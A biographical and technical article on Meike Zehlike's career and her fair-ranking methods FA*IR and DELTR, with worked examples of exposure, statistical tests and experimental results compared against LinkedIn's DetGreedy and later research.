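# Meike Zehlike: fair ranking research from Humboldt University Berlin to Zalando and IG Metall

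## Career and the ideas behind fair ranking

Meike Zehlike is a German computer scientist who works on fair ranking, the design of search engines and recommendation systems that do not rank people lower because they are women, belong to an ethnic minority or have a disability. She took her doctorate at Humboldt University Berlin and worked as a researcher at the online fashion retailer Zalando from 2021 to 2025. She then co-founded Team Passerelle, which she presents as the AI institute of the trade union IG Metall. Her best-documented methods are FA*IR and DELTR. FA*IR reorders a finished list, and by her account LinkedIn built it into its search. DELTR trains a ranking model to be fair from the start.

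Recruiters, clients who need a freelancer and people who want a partner all use search engines that rank people. When a query has hundreds of matches, most users read only the top results, so a candidate on the third page may never get a call despite being almost as good as the one at the top. These search engines usually sort people by some measure of quality, such as years of experience, education, upvotes or even inferred attractiveness. In a talk in Hamburg in March 2017, which Zierke (2017) announced in *Algorithmic Fairness and Discrimination Discovery in People Search Engines*, Zehlike described how such rankings can demote or exclude members of already disadvantaged groups, even if nobody intends it.

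### Education and doctorate

Before she began researching rankings, Zehlike studied computer science at the Technical University of Dresden from 2006 to 2014, with stays in Moscow and Lyon. For her diploma, the older German equivalent of a master's degree, she developed a machine learning algorithm that recognizes diseased blood vessels in thermographic (heat) images of the brain. According to her personal page, Nico Hoffmann and Uwe Petersohn advised her on this work. She then spent about two years in Berlin as a software developer and scrum master, the person who organizes a programming team's routine.

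In April 2016 she began doctoral research at the Technical University of Berlin, in its group for complex and distributed IT systems. She also joined SOAMED, a graduate school for software in health care and medical technology. Her research soon moved away from medicine, though her conference biographies still listed medical AI among her interests for years. From 2019 to 2021 she worked in Krishna Gummadi's social computing group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. She received her doctorate from Humboldt University. Her advisers were Ulf Leser of Humboldt, Gummadi, and Carlos Castillo of Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona.

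She visited Castillo in Barcelona in 2018 and Julia Stoyanovich at New York University in 2019. She co-wrote the FA*IR and DELTR papers with Castillo, a study of taxi drivers' incomes with Gummadi, and a long survey of fairness in ranking with Stoyanovich. Tom Sühr, whose bachelor's thesis she supervised in Berlin, was first author on the taxi study.

Sources differ on whether Zehlike's doctorate ended in 2021 or 2022, but they appear to date different events. *Fairness and Discrimination Mitigation in Rankings*, from ELLIS, the European research network of which she was a doctoral fellow, dates the research from April 2016 to April 2021. A conference biography, Progressive Governance's *Meike Zehlike* (2022), gives 2022 as the year she received the degree. Both dates would be correct if she finished the research in spring 2021 and the university conferred the degree the following year. According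 to her slides for the talk *Computer Says No!* (2026), she graduated summa cum laude and won the Humboldt Prize for the best dissertation of 2022.

On the ELLIS page, she writes that her thesis aims to detect and reduce discriminatory patterns in ranking models, so that different social groups receive equal exposure. On her personal page, she also gives this aim a philosophical label, "substantive equality of opportunity". Roughly, this is the view that a contest is fair only if it also makes up for the unequal conditions under which people prepared for it, so treating all finished applications alike is not enough.

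In 2017 the Data Transparency Lab gave 50,000 euros, the largest grant on her list, for web tools to make machine learning systems fairer, more transparent and more accountable. Her page lists two sets of tools that fit this description but doesn't say whether the grant funded either. Fairness Measures collects datasets and software for detecting discrimination, and FairSearch packages FA*IR and DELTR for developers who run their own search engines. A Google scholarship of 7,000 euros followed in 2019.

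### Zalando, 2021 to 2025

Zehlike had expected to stay at a university because she believed nobody else would pay her to work on ethics in AI. Then Zalando advertised a research post in algorithmic fairness, with an entire team for the subject, as she recalls in *Bridging the gap between academia and industry*, a Complexity Science Hub interview from her time as a visiting researcher in Vienna. She hesitated at first but warmed to the post during the job interviews. She worked as a Senior Applied Scientist in Zalando's Algorithmic Privacy and Fairness Team.

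Zehlike compares industry fairly favorably with academia. She told the interviewer that academia structurally discriminates against women, and that large technology companies understand better than older industries how to build a diverse workforce. She was more careful about academic freedom, saying that company researchers need not worry about keeping their jobs but cannot research any topic they like, because business needs still set the direction.

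Little is public about what the team built. Neither the interview nor her biographies name a Zalando system that she worked on or report that FA*IR or DELTR ran in its shop. Her four-month visit to Vienna in 2022, while she held the Zalando post, was a separate project. She worked with Fariba Karimi's group at the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute for complex systems, studying how a network's structure favors some members over others and whether particular effects correspond to particular ethical values. She said at the time that she could not apply the results at Zalando, because it is not a social network.

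Her personal page still gives Zalando as her employer. It is out of date: the slides of February 2026 end the post in 2025.

### Works councils, IG Metall and Team Passerelle

Alongside her research, Zehlike has advised organizations on ethical AI since 2020. Her slides list IG Metall, Ford's German company, the German parliament and the standards body DIN as clients. Her personal page specifies that at Ford she advised the works council, which employees elect to represent them. German law gives works councils a say when an employer introduces software that can monitor staff, so their members have to judge systems that few of them are trained to assess.

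Zehlike's work for both Ford's works council and IG Metall dealt with discrimination by algorithms in personnel management, and one project with the union dealt with promotion. Much of the work was teaching. In the Vienna interview she describes educating works councils about "people analytics", software that uses data on applicants and employees to guide decisions such as hiring. Vendors promise that it will make hiring more efficient and reduce discrimination. Zehlike objects that many of these tools rest on very questionable assumptions about what a good candidate looks like, and she shows works councils examples of tools that fail and explains why. The interview mentions no works council that changed or stopped a system on her advice, so the effect of this work is hard to judge.

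IG Metall is a large partner, with 2,015,495 members in 2025 in industries from steel and electrical goods to textiles and information technology, according to Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern*. Zehlike's contacts with the labor movement predate the consultancy. In 2019 she wrote about algorithms against discrimination for *Gegenblende*, the debate magazine of the German trade union confederation, and in 2021 she spoke at a conference of the Hans Böckler Foundation, the confederation's research foundation.

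She co-founded Team Passerelle in 2025 and is part of its management. The title page of her slides describes it as "Das KI-Institut der IG Metall", the AI institute of IG Metall. The slides do not include the names of the other founders or managers, a program, or details of whether the union owns the institute, finances it or commissions its work. The talk she gave under the institute's name is an introduction to building fair and inclusive systems, with rankings and platform work as the two cases. In June 2026 she was a guest speaker at an IG Metall reception in the Duisburg area, where she told more than 140 works council representatives that good work needs clear guardrails even in the age of intelligent machines, as boerse-global.de reported in *Germany's AI Skills Gap Exposed* (2026).

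### The basic concepts

A small example introduces the vocabulary of the field. Three men and three women apply for a job. A ranking tool scores each application out of 100, and the recruiter reads only the first four. The last column gives a weight for the attention each position attracts.

| Position | Candidate | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anton | 90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Bernd | 88 | 0.63 |
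| 3 | Carl | 86 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Dora | 85 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Eva | 84 | 0 |
| 6 | Frida | 70 | 0 |

The first four names form a **top-k ranking**, the ordered list of the k candidates the recruiter sees first. Here k is 4, and the candidates come from a pool of 6. In a real people search, the pool is far larger than k.

In this example, women are the **protected group**, a group that law or a voluntary commitment shields from discrimination. If the tool doesn't use an applicant's gender, it produces a **color-blind ranking**, one made without the protected attribute. Such a ranking may still be unfair. For instance, if the score rewards unbroken employment, anyone who took several years of parental leave will score lower, and more women than men will have done so. Zehlike's recent slides define discrimination as an act that follows from prejudice, which fits a biased recruiter better than software.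 The abstract of her 2017 talk uses a broader notion that suits rankings, because it also covers discriminatory effects without discriminatory intent.

**Group fairness** requires that groups as a whole fare similarly. Its strict form, **statistical parity**, requires the outcome to be independent of group membership, so an outsider who knows only that someone made the shortlist can't infer whether that person is a man or a woman. Half of the applicants are women, so parity calls for two women among the four, but the tool's list has one. That alone is weak evidence of bias, because a blind draw of four names from these six would produce exactly one woman one time in five. FA*IR uses a statistical test to allow for this kind of chance variation.

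To reach parity, the employer could drop Carl and move Dora and Eva up. Carl could object, since he scored two points more than Eva. His objection rests on **individual fairness**, the requirement that people with similar qualifications be treated similarly. In the 2017 abstract, Zehlike turned this into two conditions that a program can check. Everyone on the shortlist should be more qualified than everyone left off it, and the shortlist should be ordered from most to least qualified. The new list of Anton, Bernd, Dora and Eva meets the second condition but not the first.

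The weight of Carl's complaint depends on how much one trusts the scores. If the tool took three points from every woman for career breaks that have no bearing on the job, Eva's true score is 87 and she belongs ahead of him. The swap then serves both kinds of fairness. If the scores are accurate, the employer has to give up some of one kind of fairness to get more of the other. The case for group constraints in Zehlike's papers rests largely on the first possibility, that prejudice in society has already biased the data and, through it, the scores. A ranking algorithm cannot establish by itself whether that has happened.

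Counting names also does not measure **exposure**, the attention an item can expect from its position in a ranking, which falls quickly from the top. The table uses a common formula for the weights, 1/log₂(position + 1). On the tool's list, the three men receive 2.13 units of exposure and the women 0.43, so women make up half of the applicants but get about a sixth of the exposure. The revised shortlist has two women out of four, but they are in third and fourth place, so their share rises only to 36 percent. An employer who cared about exposure would have to change the order of the list as well as who is on it.

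Such changes have a price, and researchers usually express it in **NDCG** (normalized discounted cumulative gain), a standard score for ranking quality, at most 1, that gives most weight to the top positions. To calculate it, one multiplies each candidate's score by the attention weight of the position, adds up the results, and divides by the total for the best possible order:

NDCG = (sum of score × weight for the actual list) ÷ (the same sum for the ideal list)

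The tool's list has an NDCG of exactly 1 because it is ideal by the tool's own scores. The list with Dora and Eva gets 224.2 ÷ 225.1, or 0.996. With Frida in fourth place instead of Eva, the figure would be 0.97, even though Frida scored 14 points less than Eva, because the fourth position has little weight. NDCG is calculated as if the scores were accurate. If they understate women's qualifications, the swap lowers the NDCG but still gives the employer a better shortlist.

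The scores often come from **learning to rank**, which means training a model on example rankings so that it can order new items. The examples might be ten years of shortlists from the same company. If its recruiters used to rank women lower, the model will learn to do the same, and it may do so even without a gender column by using career breaks or first names as proxies.

A developer who wants to prevent this can intervene at three stages. **Pre-processing** changes the training data, for example by correcting the old shortlists before the model learns from them. **In-processing** changes the training itself, as DELTR does by penalizing the model for giving the protected group too little exposure. **Post-processing**, the approach FA*IR takes, adjusts the finished scores or ranking without changing the model. Its drawback, as Zehlike and Castillo point out in their work on DELTR, is that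 the unfair model stays in place. But post-processing requires only the scored list and each candidate's group, so an employer who bought the ranking tool from a vendor and cannot retrain it can still use this approach.

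## FA*IR: a statistical test for the top of a ranking

FA*IR takes a finished list of scored candidates and moves members of a protected group up wherever too few of them appear. Zehlike and Bonchi presented it in *FA*IR* (2017), written with Carlos Castillo, Sara Hajian, Mohamed Megahed and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, as a way to keep a list fair wherever the reader stops. In January 2017 they collected search results from XING, a career site that recruiters use mostly in German-speaking countries. A search for economists returned one woman among the first ten results, but women made up 27 percent of the first forty.

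### The test

FA*IR checks every prefix of the list, from the first name alone to the first k names. The user supplies a minimum proportion p for the protected group. For each prefix, the test calculates how likely it would be to get at most as many protected candidates as the prefix contains if each position were filled by tossing a coin that lands on "protected" with probability p.

For a prefix of i positions with x protected candidates, the answer is the binomial distribution function:

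F(x; i, p) = sum over j = 0 to x of C(i, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(i − j)

C(i, j) is the number of ways to choose j positions out of i. The prefix fails if F is at most a significance level α, which is 0.1 in the paper.

If p = 0.5 and women are the protected group, the probability that the first three candidates are all men is 1/8, or 12.5 percent, so the list still passes. For the first four, it is 1/16, or 6.25 percent, so the list needs at least one woman by position 4. The probability of at most one woman among the first seven is also 6.25 percent, so the list needs at least two by position 7. The probability of at most two among the first nine is 9.0 percent, so the list needs a third by position 9.

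These minimums are well below half. Even with p at 0.5, a list of ten with three women passes, because a fair coin often produces such a list. The shortlist of Anton, Bernd, Carl and Dora from the earlier example passes too. A list never fails the test for having too many women.

For the XING results, with p = 0.4, the test requires one member of the minority gender by position 5 and two by position 9. The list of copywriters fails at position 5 because the first woman is in seventh place. The list of economists fails at position 9. The list of market research analysts, where men are the minority, passes at p = 0.4 but fails at p = 0.5.

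### The algorithm

The algorithm first sorts the candidates by score into two queues, one for the protected group and one for everyone else. It then calculates a table of the minimum number of protected candidates required at each position, and fills the list from the top. If the list needs another protected candidate to meet the minimum at the next position, the algorithm takes the one with the highest score. Otherwise, it takes the higher-scoring of the two candidates at the front of the queues.

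In the following example, eight men (M1 to M8) have higher scores than any woman (W1, W2 and so on).

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of women | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Color-blind list | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | M6 | M7 | M8 | W1 | W2 |
| FA*IR list | M1 | M2 | M3 | W1 | M4 | M5 | W2 | M6 | W3 | M7 |

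W1 rises from ninth place to fourth, W3 enters the list and M8 drops out. The order within each group stays the same, so only the positions of men relative to women change.

Zehlike and colleagues prove that no other list that passes the test and keeps this order within groups does better on their two measures of quality. Both measures are based on the person who fares worst rather than on an average. The first is the largest score gap between someone left off the list and a lower-scoring person on it. The second is the largest score gap between someone on the list and a lower-scoring person ranked above them. An employer can therefore see the loss in individual fairness and name the person who bears it. In the example that person is M8, who scored higher than W3.

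### Correcting for repeated tests

A significance level of 0.1 should mean that the test wrongly rejects a fair list one time in ten. But FA*IR tests every prefix, and each test is another chance to fail. For a list of ten filled by tossing a fair coin, the probabilities are:

- no woman in the first four positions: 1/16, or 8/128
- one woman in the first four, then none in the next three: 4/16 × 1/8, or 4/128
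- enough women at positions 4 and 7, but only two by position 9: 18/128 × 1/4, or 4.5/128

Together they total 16.5/128, or 12.9 percent. The excess grows with the length of the list, so each test has to be stricter. With p = 0.5 and 1,000 positions, the corrected significance level is 0.0096 in the 2017 paper. A standard correction for independent tests would give about 0.0001, which is far too strict because the prefixes overlap. A list that passes at position 500 will probably also pass at 501.

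The first version of this correction did not always yield a suitable significance level. It yielded none for 40 positions when p was 0.4 or lower, and none for 100 positions when p was 0.2 or lower. Because minimum counts are whole numbers, lowering the level changes nothing until a minimum moves down by one position, and then the failure rate jumps.

Zehlike, Sühr and Castillo (2020), in *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA*IR with Two Protected Groups*, solved this by searching through the possible tables instead of the levels. For a given p and k there are finitely many tables, which can be ordered by the sum of their entries. At each step, the new procedure calculates the exact failure rate of a table and halves the range of candidates. It then picks the table whose rate is closest to the target. For the list of ten, the first new table moves the third required woman from position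 9 to position 10, which lowers the failure rate to 11.1 percent. The next sets the minimums at positions 5, 8 and 10, which lowers it to 7.5 percent. No table gives exactly 10 percent, so the procedure picks the one at 11.1 percent. They added this fix to FairSearch.

A second weakness is that the coin-toss model treats the pool of candidates as unlimited. The earlier example had three men and three women for four places, so a shortlist without a woman was impossible, yet the binomial formula gives it a probability of 1/16. In *hyperFA*IR*, Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) instead draw candidates from the actual pool without replacement, so the probability of drawing a woman depends on how many women remain. They keep FA*IR's re-ranking step but find the corrected significance level by simulation. They shuffle the pool many times, record the worst test result in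 each shuffle and use the distribution of those results to set the level.

As a rule of thumb, the two models start to differ when the list includes more than a tenth of the pool. The binomial model is therefore adequate for a search engine with thousands of matches, but not for a hiring round in which 20 of 60 applicants get an interview. In one group of students that Cartier van Dissel and colleagues ranked by grades, women were so concentrated near the top that roughly the last 30 percent of the list was all male. Their test detected this imbalance, but the binomial test did not.

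### Who chooses p

FA*IR cannot detect prejudice in the scores, so Zehlike and colleagues rely on the user to know when the original ranking rests on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. p should come from a law or a voluntary commitment. Their examples are a US goal that 12 percent of workers in federal agencies be people with disabilities, and a Spanish rule that women make up at least 40 percent of candidates in larger voting districts.

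They add that in a real application the protected group and the minimum are unambiguous. That seems too optimistic. Few private employers have a statutory quota for the first page of a candidate search, and someone has to decide whether p should reflect the population, the applicants or the qualified applicants. In their own experiments, they set p to a multiple of 0.1 close to the group's share of the data.

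Setting p too high or too low can do harm. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2021), in their survey *Fairness in Ranking*, warn that a very high p pushes many protected candidates above everyone else. This would make sense only if the scores were extremely biased against those candidates, and they doubt that a ranking that biased should be repaired rather than discarded.

### The experiments

The 2017 paper compares FA*IR with the color-blind ranking and with a method that Michael Feldman and colleagues published in 2015. Feldman's method changes the scores. For instance, a woman who scores better than 80 percent of women receives the score of a man who scores better than 80 percent of men. The table shows three of the ten comparisons. The last column gives the number of places lost by the listed candidate who outscores someone ranked higher by the widest margin.

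| Data and protected group | Method | Protected share of list | NDCG | Places lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, African Americans | Color-blind | 25% | 1.000 | 0 |
| | FA*IR, p = 0.5 | 46% | 0.986 | 319 |
| | Feldman | 51% | 0.978 | 393 |
| COMPAS, women | Color-blind | 28% | 1.000 | 0 |
| | FA*IR, p = 0.2 | 28% | 1.000 | 1 |
| | Feldman | 19% | 0.997 | 278 |
| SAT, women | Color-blind | 49% | 1.000 | 0 |
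| | FA*IR, p = 0.6 | 57% | 1.000 | 365 |
| | Feldman | 56% | 1.000 | 241 |

COMPAS is a questionnaire-based tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Zehlike and her coauthors ranked about 18,000 people from least to most likely to reoffend and took the first 1,000, as if to choose candidates for a pardon. African Americans made up 51 percent of the data but 25 percent of the color-blind list. FA*IR raised their share to 46 percent and lowered NDCG by 0.014.

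NDCG gives little weight to positions far down the list, so this small loss doesn't reflect how much some individuals lost. One person fell 319 places and ended up below someone whose score was worse by a fifth of the whole range. How unjust that is depends on how accurate the scores are, and journalists had already accused COMPAS of overstating the risk for African Americans. FA*IR did less harm than Feldman's method on every measure here, but the comparison is somewhat biased in its favor because it also changed the ranking less, stopping at 46 percent where Feldman's method reached 51.

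FA*IR's advantage is clearer for women on COMPAS. Women were already overrepresented among the people with the lowest predicted risk, so FA*IR did not change their share. Feldman's method, which matches the score distributions of women and men in both directions, cut that share from 28 to 19 percent.

On the SAT, a US college admission test with 1.6 million results, Feldman's method did better. Both methods brought the share of women in the top 1,500 to nearly the same level, but FA*IR moved one test-taker down 365 places, compared with 241 under Feldman's method. The largest score gap between someone left out and someone let in was also twice as wide under FA*IR, though both gaps were under 1 percent of the score range. So many scores are nearly equal that a tiny difference in score corresponds to hundreds of places in the ranking.

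We can learn less from the XING data, which Zehlike and her co-authors released with the paper, than the opening example suggests. They gathered the first 40 profiles for each of 54 searches but used only three of the searches. XING's own scores are secret, so they built a substitute by adding months of work and education and multiplying the sum by the number of profile views. When ranked by that score, all three lists already satisfied the minimums, and FA*IR changed nothing. The experiment therefore did not repair the lopsided lists that XING had actually shown. It also ranked all 40 people in a pool of 40, which is where the coin model fits worst.

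### Several protected groups

The original algorithm handles one protected group. *Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups* (Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues, 2022) extends it to several, so that an employer can protect both women and an ethnic minority. Each group has its own minimum proportion. The test replaces the coin with an unevenly weighted die, whose repeated throws follow the multinomial distribution.

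The table of minimums now becomes a tree. Suppose groups A and B each have a minimum of one third, with α at 0.1 and no correction. If neither group appears in the first three positions, the probability is 1/27, or 3.7 percent, and the list fails. One candidate from either group raises the probability to 4/27, or 14.8 percent, and the list passes. Later requirements depend on which group that candidate came from, and every later choice adds branches. Zehlike acknowledges on her personal page that the extension takes more time and memory than the original. She also reports only small departures from the color-blind ranking on real data.

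### LinkedIn and DetGreedy

Zehlike writes in her February 2026 slides that LinkedIn integrated her first publication into its search to guarantee fairer results. In the same slides, she presents LinkedIn's algorithm, DetGreedy, as a separate method and compares it with FA*IR. LinkedIn engineers Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi described their system in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019).

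Like FA*IR, DetGreedy keeps a queue for each group and fills the list from the top, but it sets its minimums without a significance test. In the first i positions, a group with target share p must have at least p × i members, rounded down, and at most p × i, rounded up. With two groups and p = 0.5, the first ten positions must include five women, whereas three are enough under FA*IR.

Geyik and colleagues cite the 2017 paper and call FA*IR similar to DetGreedy for a single protected group, but with a "considerable difference" in how it calculates the minimum. They say they preferred their own rule because it is simpler to explain than a significance test such as FA*IR's. By LinkedIn's account, then, the company's search used a closely related algorithm without the statistical test, not FA*IR itself. Their paper shows at most that LinkedIn's engineers knew Zehlike's work and arrived at a similar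 design.

LinkedIn's results are nevertheless the best evidence that re-ranking of this type works in practice. In 2018 the company gave a random half of several hundred thousand recruiters the new ranking for three weeks. The target for each search was the gender distribution among all matching members. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33 to 95 percent. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered positively did not change significantly. The trial did not measure who got hired. LinkedIn then introduced the system for all users of its recruiting product.

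### Comparing candidates across groups

Zehlike also goes too far when she writes in the slides that FA*IR never compares candidates from different groups. The 2017 algorithm compares the two queues at every position where the minimum is already met. The multi-group version, as she describes it two slides earlier, also takes the best of all candidates once every group has enough. She bases on this claim her argument that FA*IR can deal with intersectional discrimination, which affects people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, while DetGreedy ignores the problem because it does compare candidates from different groups.

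The survey makes a narrower, stronger argument about positions where several groups are below their minimum at the same time. DetGreedy gives the position to the group with the highest-scoring candidate, while FA*IR, according to the slides, picks one of the groups at random. DetGreedy's rule depends on scores meaning the same thing in every group. Zehlike and colleagues object that scores often understate merit most for people who face several kinds of discrimination. If a tool underrates Black women more than white women and both groups are due a place, DetGreedy will favor the white woman, which a random choice avoids.

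The difference matters less often than the slides suggest. Geyik and colleagues prove that DetGreedy always meets its minimums with up to three groups, so two groups can never require the same position. That conflict can arise only with four or more groups, for example when an employer combines two genders with two ethnic categories. LinkedIn's system balanced only gender. FA*IR's random choice helps Black women only if the employer enters them as a separate group. Cai (2026) points out in *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* that minimums for women and for Black candidates do not guarantee an adequate number of Black women.

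### Fair top-k selection in 2026

Cai's paper is mostly about computation, but one motive for it is legal. Methods such as FA*IR apply their quotas after scoring, so they may in effect use different selection criteria for different groups, which can be risky under US law. Cai instead changes the scoring formula for everyone. A college that weights grades and test scores equally might find that a 60–40 weighting admits enough women and enough Black applicants, with no adjustment by group. Finding such weights is NP-hard when there are many protected groups and tied scores, even for a formula with just two ingredients, which means that no known method is fast in every case. It remains practical when both the shortlist and the number of groups are small. Sometimes no acceptable weights exist, and an employer who receives only finished scores from a vendor cannot use the approach.

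Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Aggregation*, start from several rankings instead of one, such as lists from five interviewers. They give the first efficient algorithm that finds the fair top-k list with the smallest total distance to all of them, subject to a minimum and a maximum share for each group. These limits apply only to the top k as a whole, so all the protected candidates in it could be in the last places. FA*IR prevents this by checking every prefix of the ranking.

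## Does fairness cost efficiency? A trained ranker and a taxi platform

Zehlike ended her February 2026 talk by claiming that fairness and efficiency are not opposites. Her DELTR experiments with trained rankings and her simulation of a taxi platform support a weaker claim. In the ranking experiments, treating equally able people equally made the rankings slightly more accurate, but lifting a group above its measured performance usually made the rankings less accurate. In the taxi simulation, the methods that came closest to equal incomes cut the average income by about 40 percent.

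### How DELTR works

DELTR stands for Disparate Exposure in Learning to Rank. Zehlike and Castillo (2018), in *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, built it on ListNet, a standard learning-to-rank algorithm. ListNet scores each candidate with a weighted sum of features, such as grades and test results, and converts the scores into each candidate's probability of coming first:

P(i) = exp(score of i) ÷ (sum of exp(score) over all candidates)

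It does the same with the example rankings. The loss L measures how far the model's probabilities are from those in the examples, and training adjusts the weights to make L as small as possible. DELTR adds a penalty for unfairness, U:

loss = L + γU

U = max(0, average exposure of the unprotected group − average exposure of the protected group)²

A candidate's exposure here is the probability of being ranked first multiplied by v₁, the attention weight of the first position. The user chooses γ, which sets how much weight unfairness gets relative to accuracy.

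Suppose v₁ is 1 and a model gives Anton a score of 2, Bernd 1, Dora 1 and Eva 0. Their probabilities of coming first are 0.534, 0.197, 0.197 and 0.072. The men average 0.366 and the women 0.134, so U is the square of the gap, about 0.053. If the men and women swapped scores, U would be 0, because the penalty applies only when the protected group has less exposure.

In a long list, everyone's chance of coming first is tiny, and so is U. With 200 candidates, the average exposure is 0.005, and a gap of that size gives a U of 0.000025, so the experiments use values of γ from 3,000 to 50 million. A γ that works for one list may be useless for another, and Zehlike and Castillo had no systematic way to choose it. U also compares only averages, so one woman with a very high score can bring it to zero while all the other women stay at the bottom.

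Developers can use DELTR and FA\*IR through FairSearch, which Zehlike and Castillo released with Tom Sühr and Ivan Kitanovski (*FAIRSEARCH*, 2019). It consists of open-source libraries for Python and Java and plug-ins for Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine. The grant from the Data Transparency Lab paid for this work. For DELTR, the developer trains a model offline and uploads it. Elasticsearch then runs its ordinary search, and the model reorders the top results, for instance the first 1,000. The model cannot help a candidate whom the ordinary search has left out.

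### The ranking experiments

Zehlike and Castillo compared DELTR with a color-blind version of ListNet and a standard version that used the protected attribute. They also tried FA\*IR in two ways, as post-processing on the standard model's output and as pre-processing on the training data.

The first task was to find experts on 60 technical topics among people who wrote to the mailing lists of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets web standards. About a tenth of them were women. The researchers knew of no suitable dataset with proven discrimination, so they created the bias themselves by ordering the training lists with male experts first, then female experts, male non-experts and female non-experts.

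The other tasks were to rank students by their expected first-year grades. One dataset covered five years of engineering students at a Chilean university, with either women or students from public high schools as the protected group. The other covered American law students, with either women or Black students as the protected group.

In the table, the first number in each cell is relevance and the second is the protected group's exposure divided by the other group's, so 1 means equal exposure. Relevance for the experts is the share of true experts in the top ten. For students it is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the grades and 0 if the two are unrelated. The DELTR results use the larger of its two values of γ. FA\*IR is applied as post-processing, once with p equal to the protected group's share of the data and once with p 0.1 higher.

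| Task and protected group | Color-blind | Standard | DELTR | FA\*IR | FA\*IR, higher p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W3C experts, women | 0.182 / 0.94 | 0.178 / 0.76 | 0.180 / 0.83 | 0.178 / 0.82 | 0.178 / 0.97 |
| Engineering, public schools | 0.382 / 0.96 | 0.390 / 1.07 | 0.391 / 1.08 | 0.390 / 1.07 | 0.385 / 1.08 |
| Engineering, women | 0.382 / 0.91 | 0.384 / 0.86 | 0.370 / 0.98 | 0.384 / 0.89 | 0.356 / 0.97 |
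| Law, women | 0.200 / 0.99 | 0.202 / 0.93 | 0.199 / 0.99 | 0.182 / 0.97 | 0.143 / 1.07 |
| Law, Black students | 0.195 / 0.95 | 0.184 / 0.85 | 0.130 / 1.01 | 0.140 / 0.94 | 0.080 / 1.09 |

On the W3C data, the standard model learned the injected bias and put all women at the bottom, even the experts. DELTR improved both women's exposure and the relevance of the results, consistent with Zehlike's claim, but the gain in relevance was tiny. The tests covered 60 topics with ten places each, so the scores correspond to about 107 experts found by the standard model, 108 by DELTR and 109 by the color-blind model, which leaves out gender and performed best.

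For the Chilean public-school students, including the protected attribute in the model raised both relevance and exposure. These students did worse on the admission test but earned higher university grades than private-school students with the same test scores, and a model that included school type could allow for this. DELTR's penalty contributed almost nothing to the gain, because the standard model already gave public-school students more exposure than private-school students.

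In the remaining three experiments, the protected group had lower first-year grades on average, and giving it more exposure usually reduced relevance. For women in engineering, DELTR raised the exposure ratio from 0.86 to 0.98 and lowered Kendall's tau from 0.384 to 0.370. The drop was largest when the protected group was Black law students. The standard model had put all of them at the bottom, including those with good grades and test results. DELTR gave them slightly more exposure than white students, but tau fell from 0.184 to 0.130. Ignoring ties, DELTR put 56.5 percent of pairs of students in the right order, compared with 59.2 percent for the standard model. The color-blind model reached 59.8 percent with an exposure ratio of 0.95.

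These losses, like a loss of NDCG, are real only if the underlying scores, here first-year grades, are fair to both groups. Zehlike and Castillo justify accepting the losses on grounds of substantive equality of opportunity, which applies even when the grades are correct.

### Is training better than re-ranking?

The paper's detailed results do not support its abstract's claim that DELTR beats pre- and post-processing on relevance and exposure "across all tested scenarios". On the W3C data, FA\*IR with the higher p gave women nearly equal exposure, while DELTR reached a ratio of only 0.83 and found about one more expert in 600 places. For women in engineering, DELTR with the smaller γ had the same relevance as FA\*IR with the lower p but less exposure, 0.86 against 0.89. DELTR's advantage is clearest for women in the law data, where it reached nearly equal exposure with a tau of 0.199, while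 both versions of FA\*IR in the table lost much more relevance.

The setup also favored DELTR. FA\*IR started only from the standard model, which had learned the bias, and not from the color-blind one. DELTR also trains for exposure, while FA\*IR aims for minimum numbers of protected candidates.

Pre-processing went badly wrong when FA\*IR reordered the W3C training lists with the higher p. The model trained on them ranked men low because they were men. Women received twice as much exposure as men, and the share of experts in the top ten fell from 0.178 to 0.052. DELTR is much less likely to overshoot because its penalty stops once the groups have equal exposure.

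Later researchers disagree about where to intervene. In *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019), Ashudeep Singh and Thorsten Joachims also favor training for fairness but report that their method does better than DELTR. In *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues keep DELTR's measure of exposure but count only the candidates in the top k, whereas DELTR averages over the whole list, including people a recruiter never sees. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also argue that in-processing finds the best possible trade-off, so any further gain in fairness must reduce quality.

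Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026), in *Scoring Is Not Enough*, prove that this cannot hold for all rankings. Suppose two men and two women are equally qualified. A scoring model scores each person separately, so both women get the same score and so do both men. Unless all four tie, one group takes the top two places. If the men come first, they average 0.82 units of attention and the women 0.47, using the weights from the shortlist example. A re-ranking algorithm works on the whole list and can put one woman first, then the two men, then the other woman. The averages become 0.57 for men and 0.72 for women, which narrows the gap without lowering the ranking's quality. Adding randomness to the scores does not always solve the problem.

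Singh and colleagues also tested a re-ranking method that builds the list position by position while keeping several promising versions. It often came close to the best possible trade-off. In their proof, however, they assume that the algorithm is given everyone's true qualifications, which it isn't when prejudice has distorted the scores.

### The legal objection to re-ranking

An early version of the DELTR paper, by Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo (2018), also makes a legal case against post-processing, based on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 US Supreme Court decision. New Haven's fire department had discarded the results of a test on which white firefighters scored significantly better than Black ones. The court ruled that this was racial discrimination against the white firefighters, because the department had no strong evidence that it would lose a discrimination suit if it used the results.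 Employers may, however, consider a test's racial impact when designing it.

Zehlike and colleagues argue that a re-ranking algorithm, like New Haven, overrides the results of a lawful procedure on the basis of race, whereas DELTR accounts for racial impact at the design stage. The objection also applies to FA\*IR, which Zehlike and Castillo had published a year earlier. The final version of the DELTR paper, from 2020, omits the argument.

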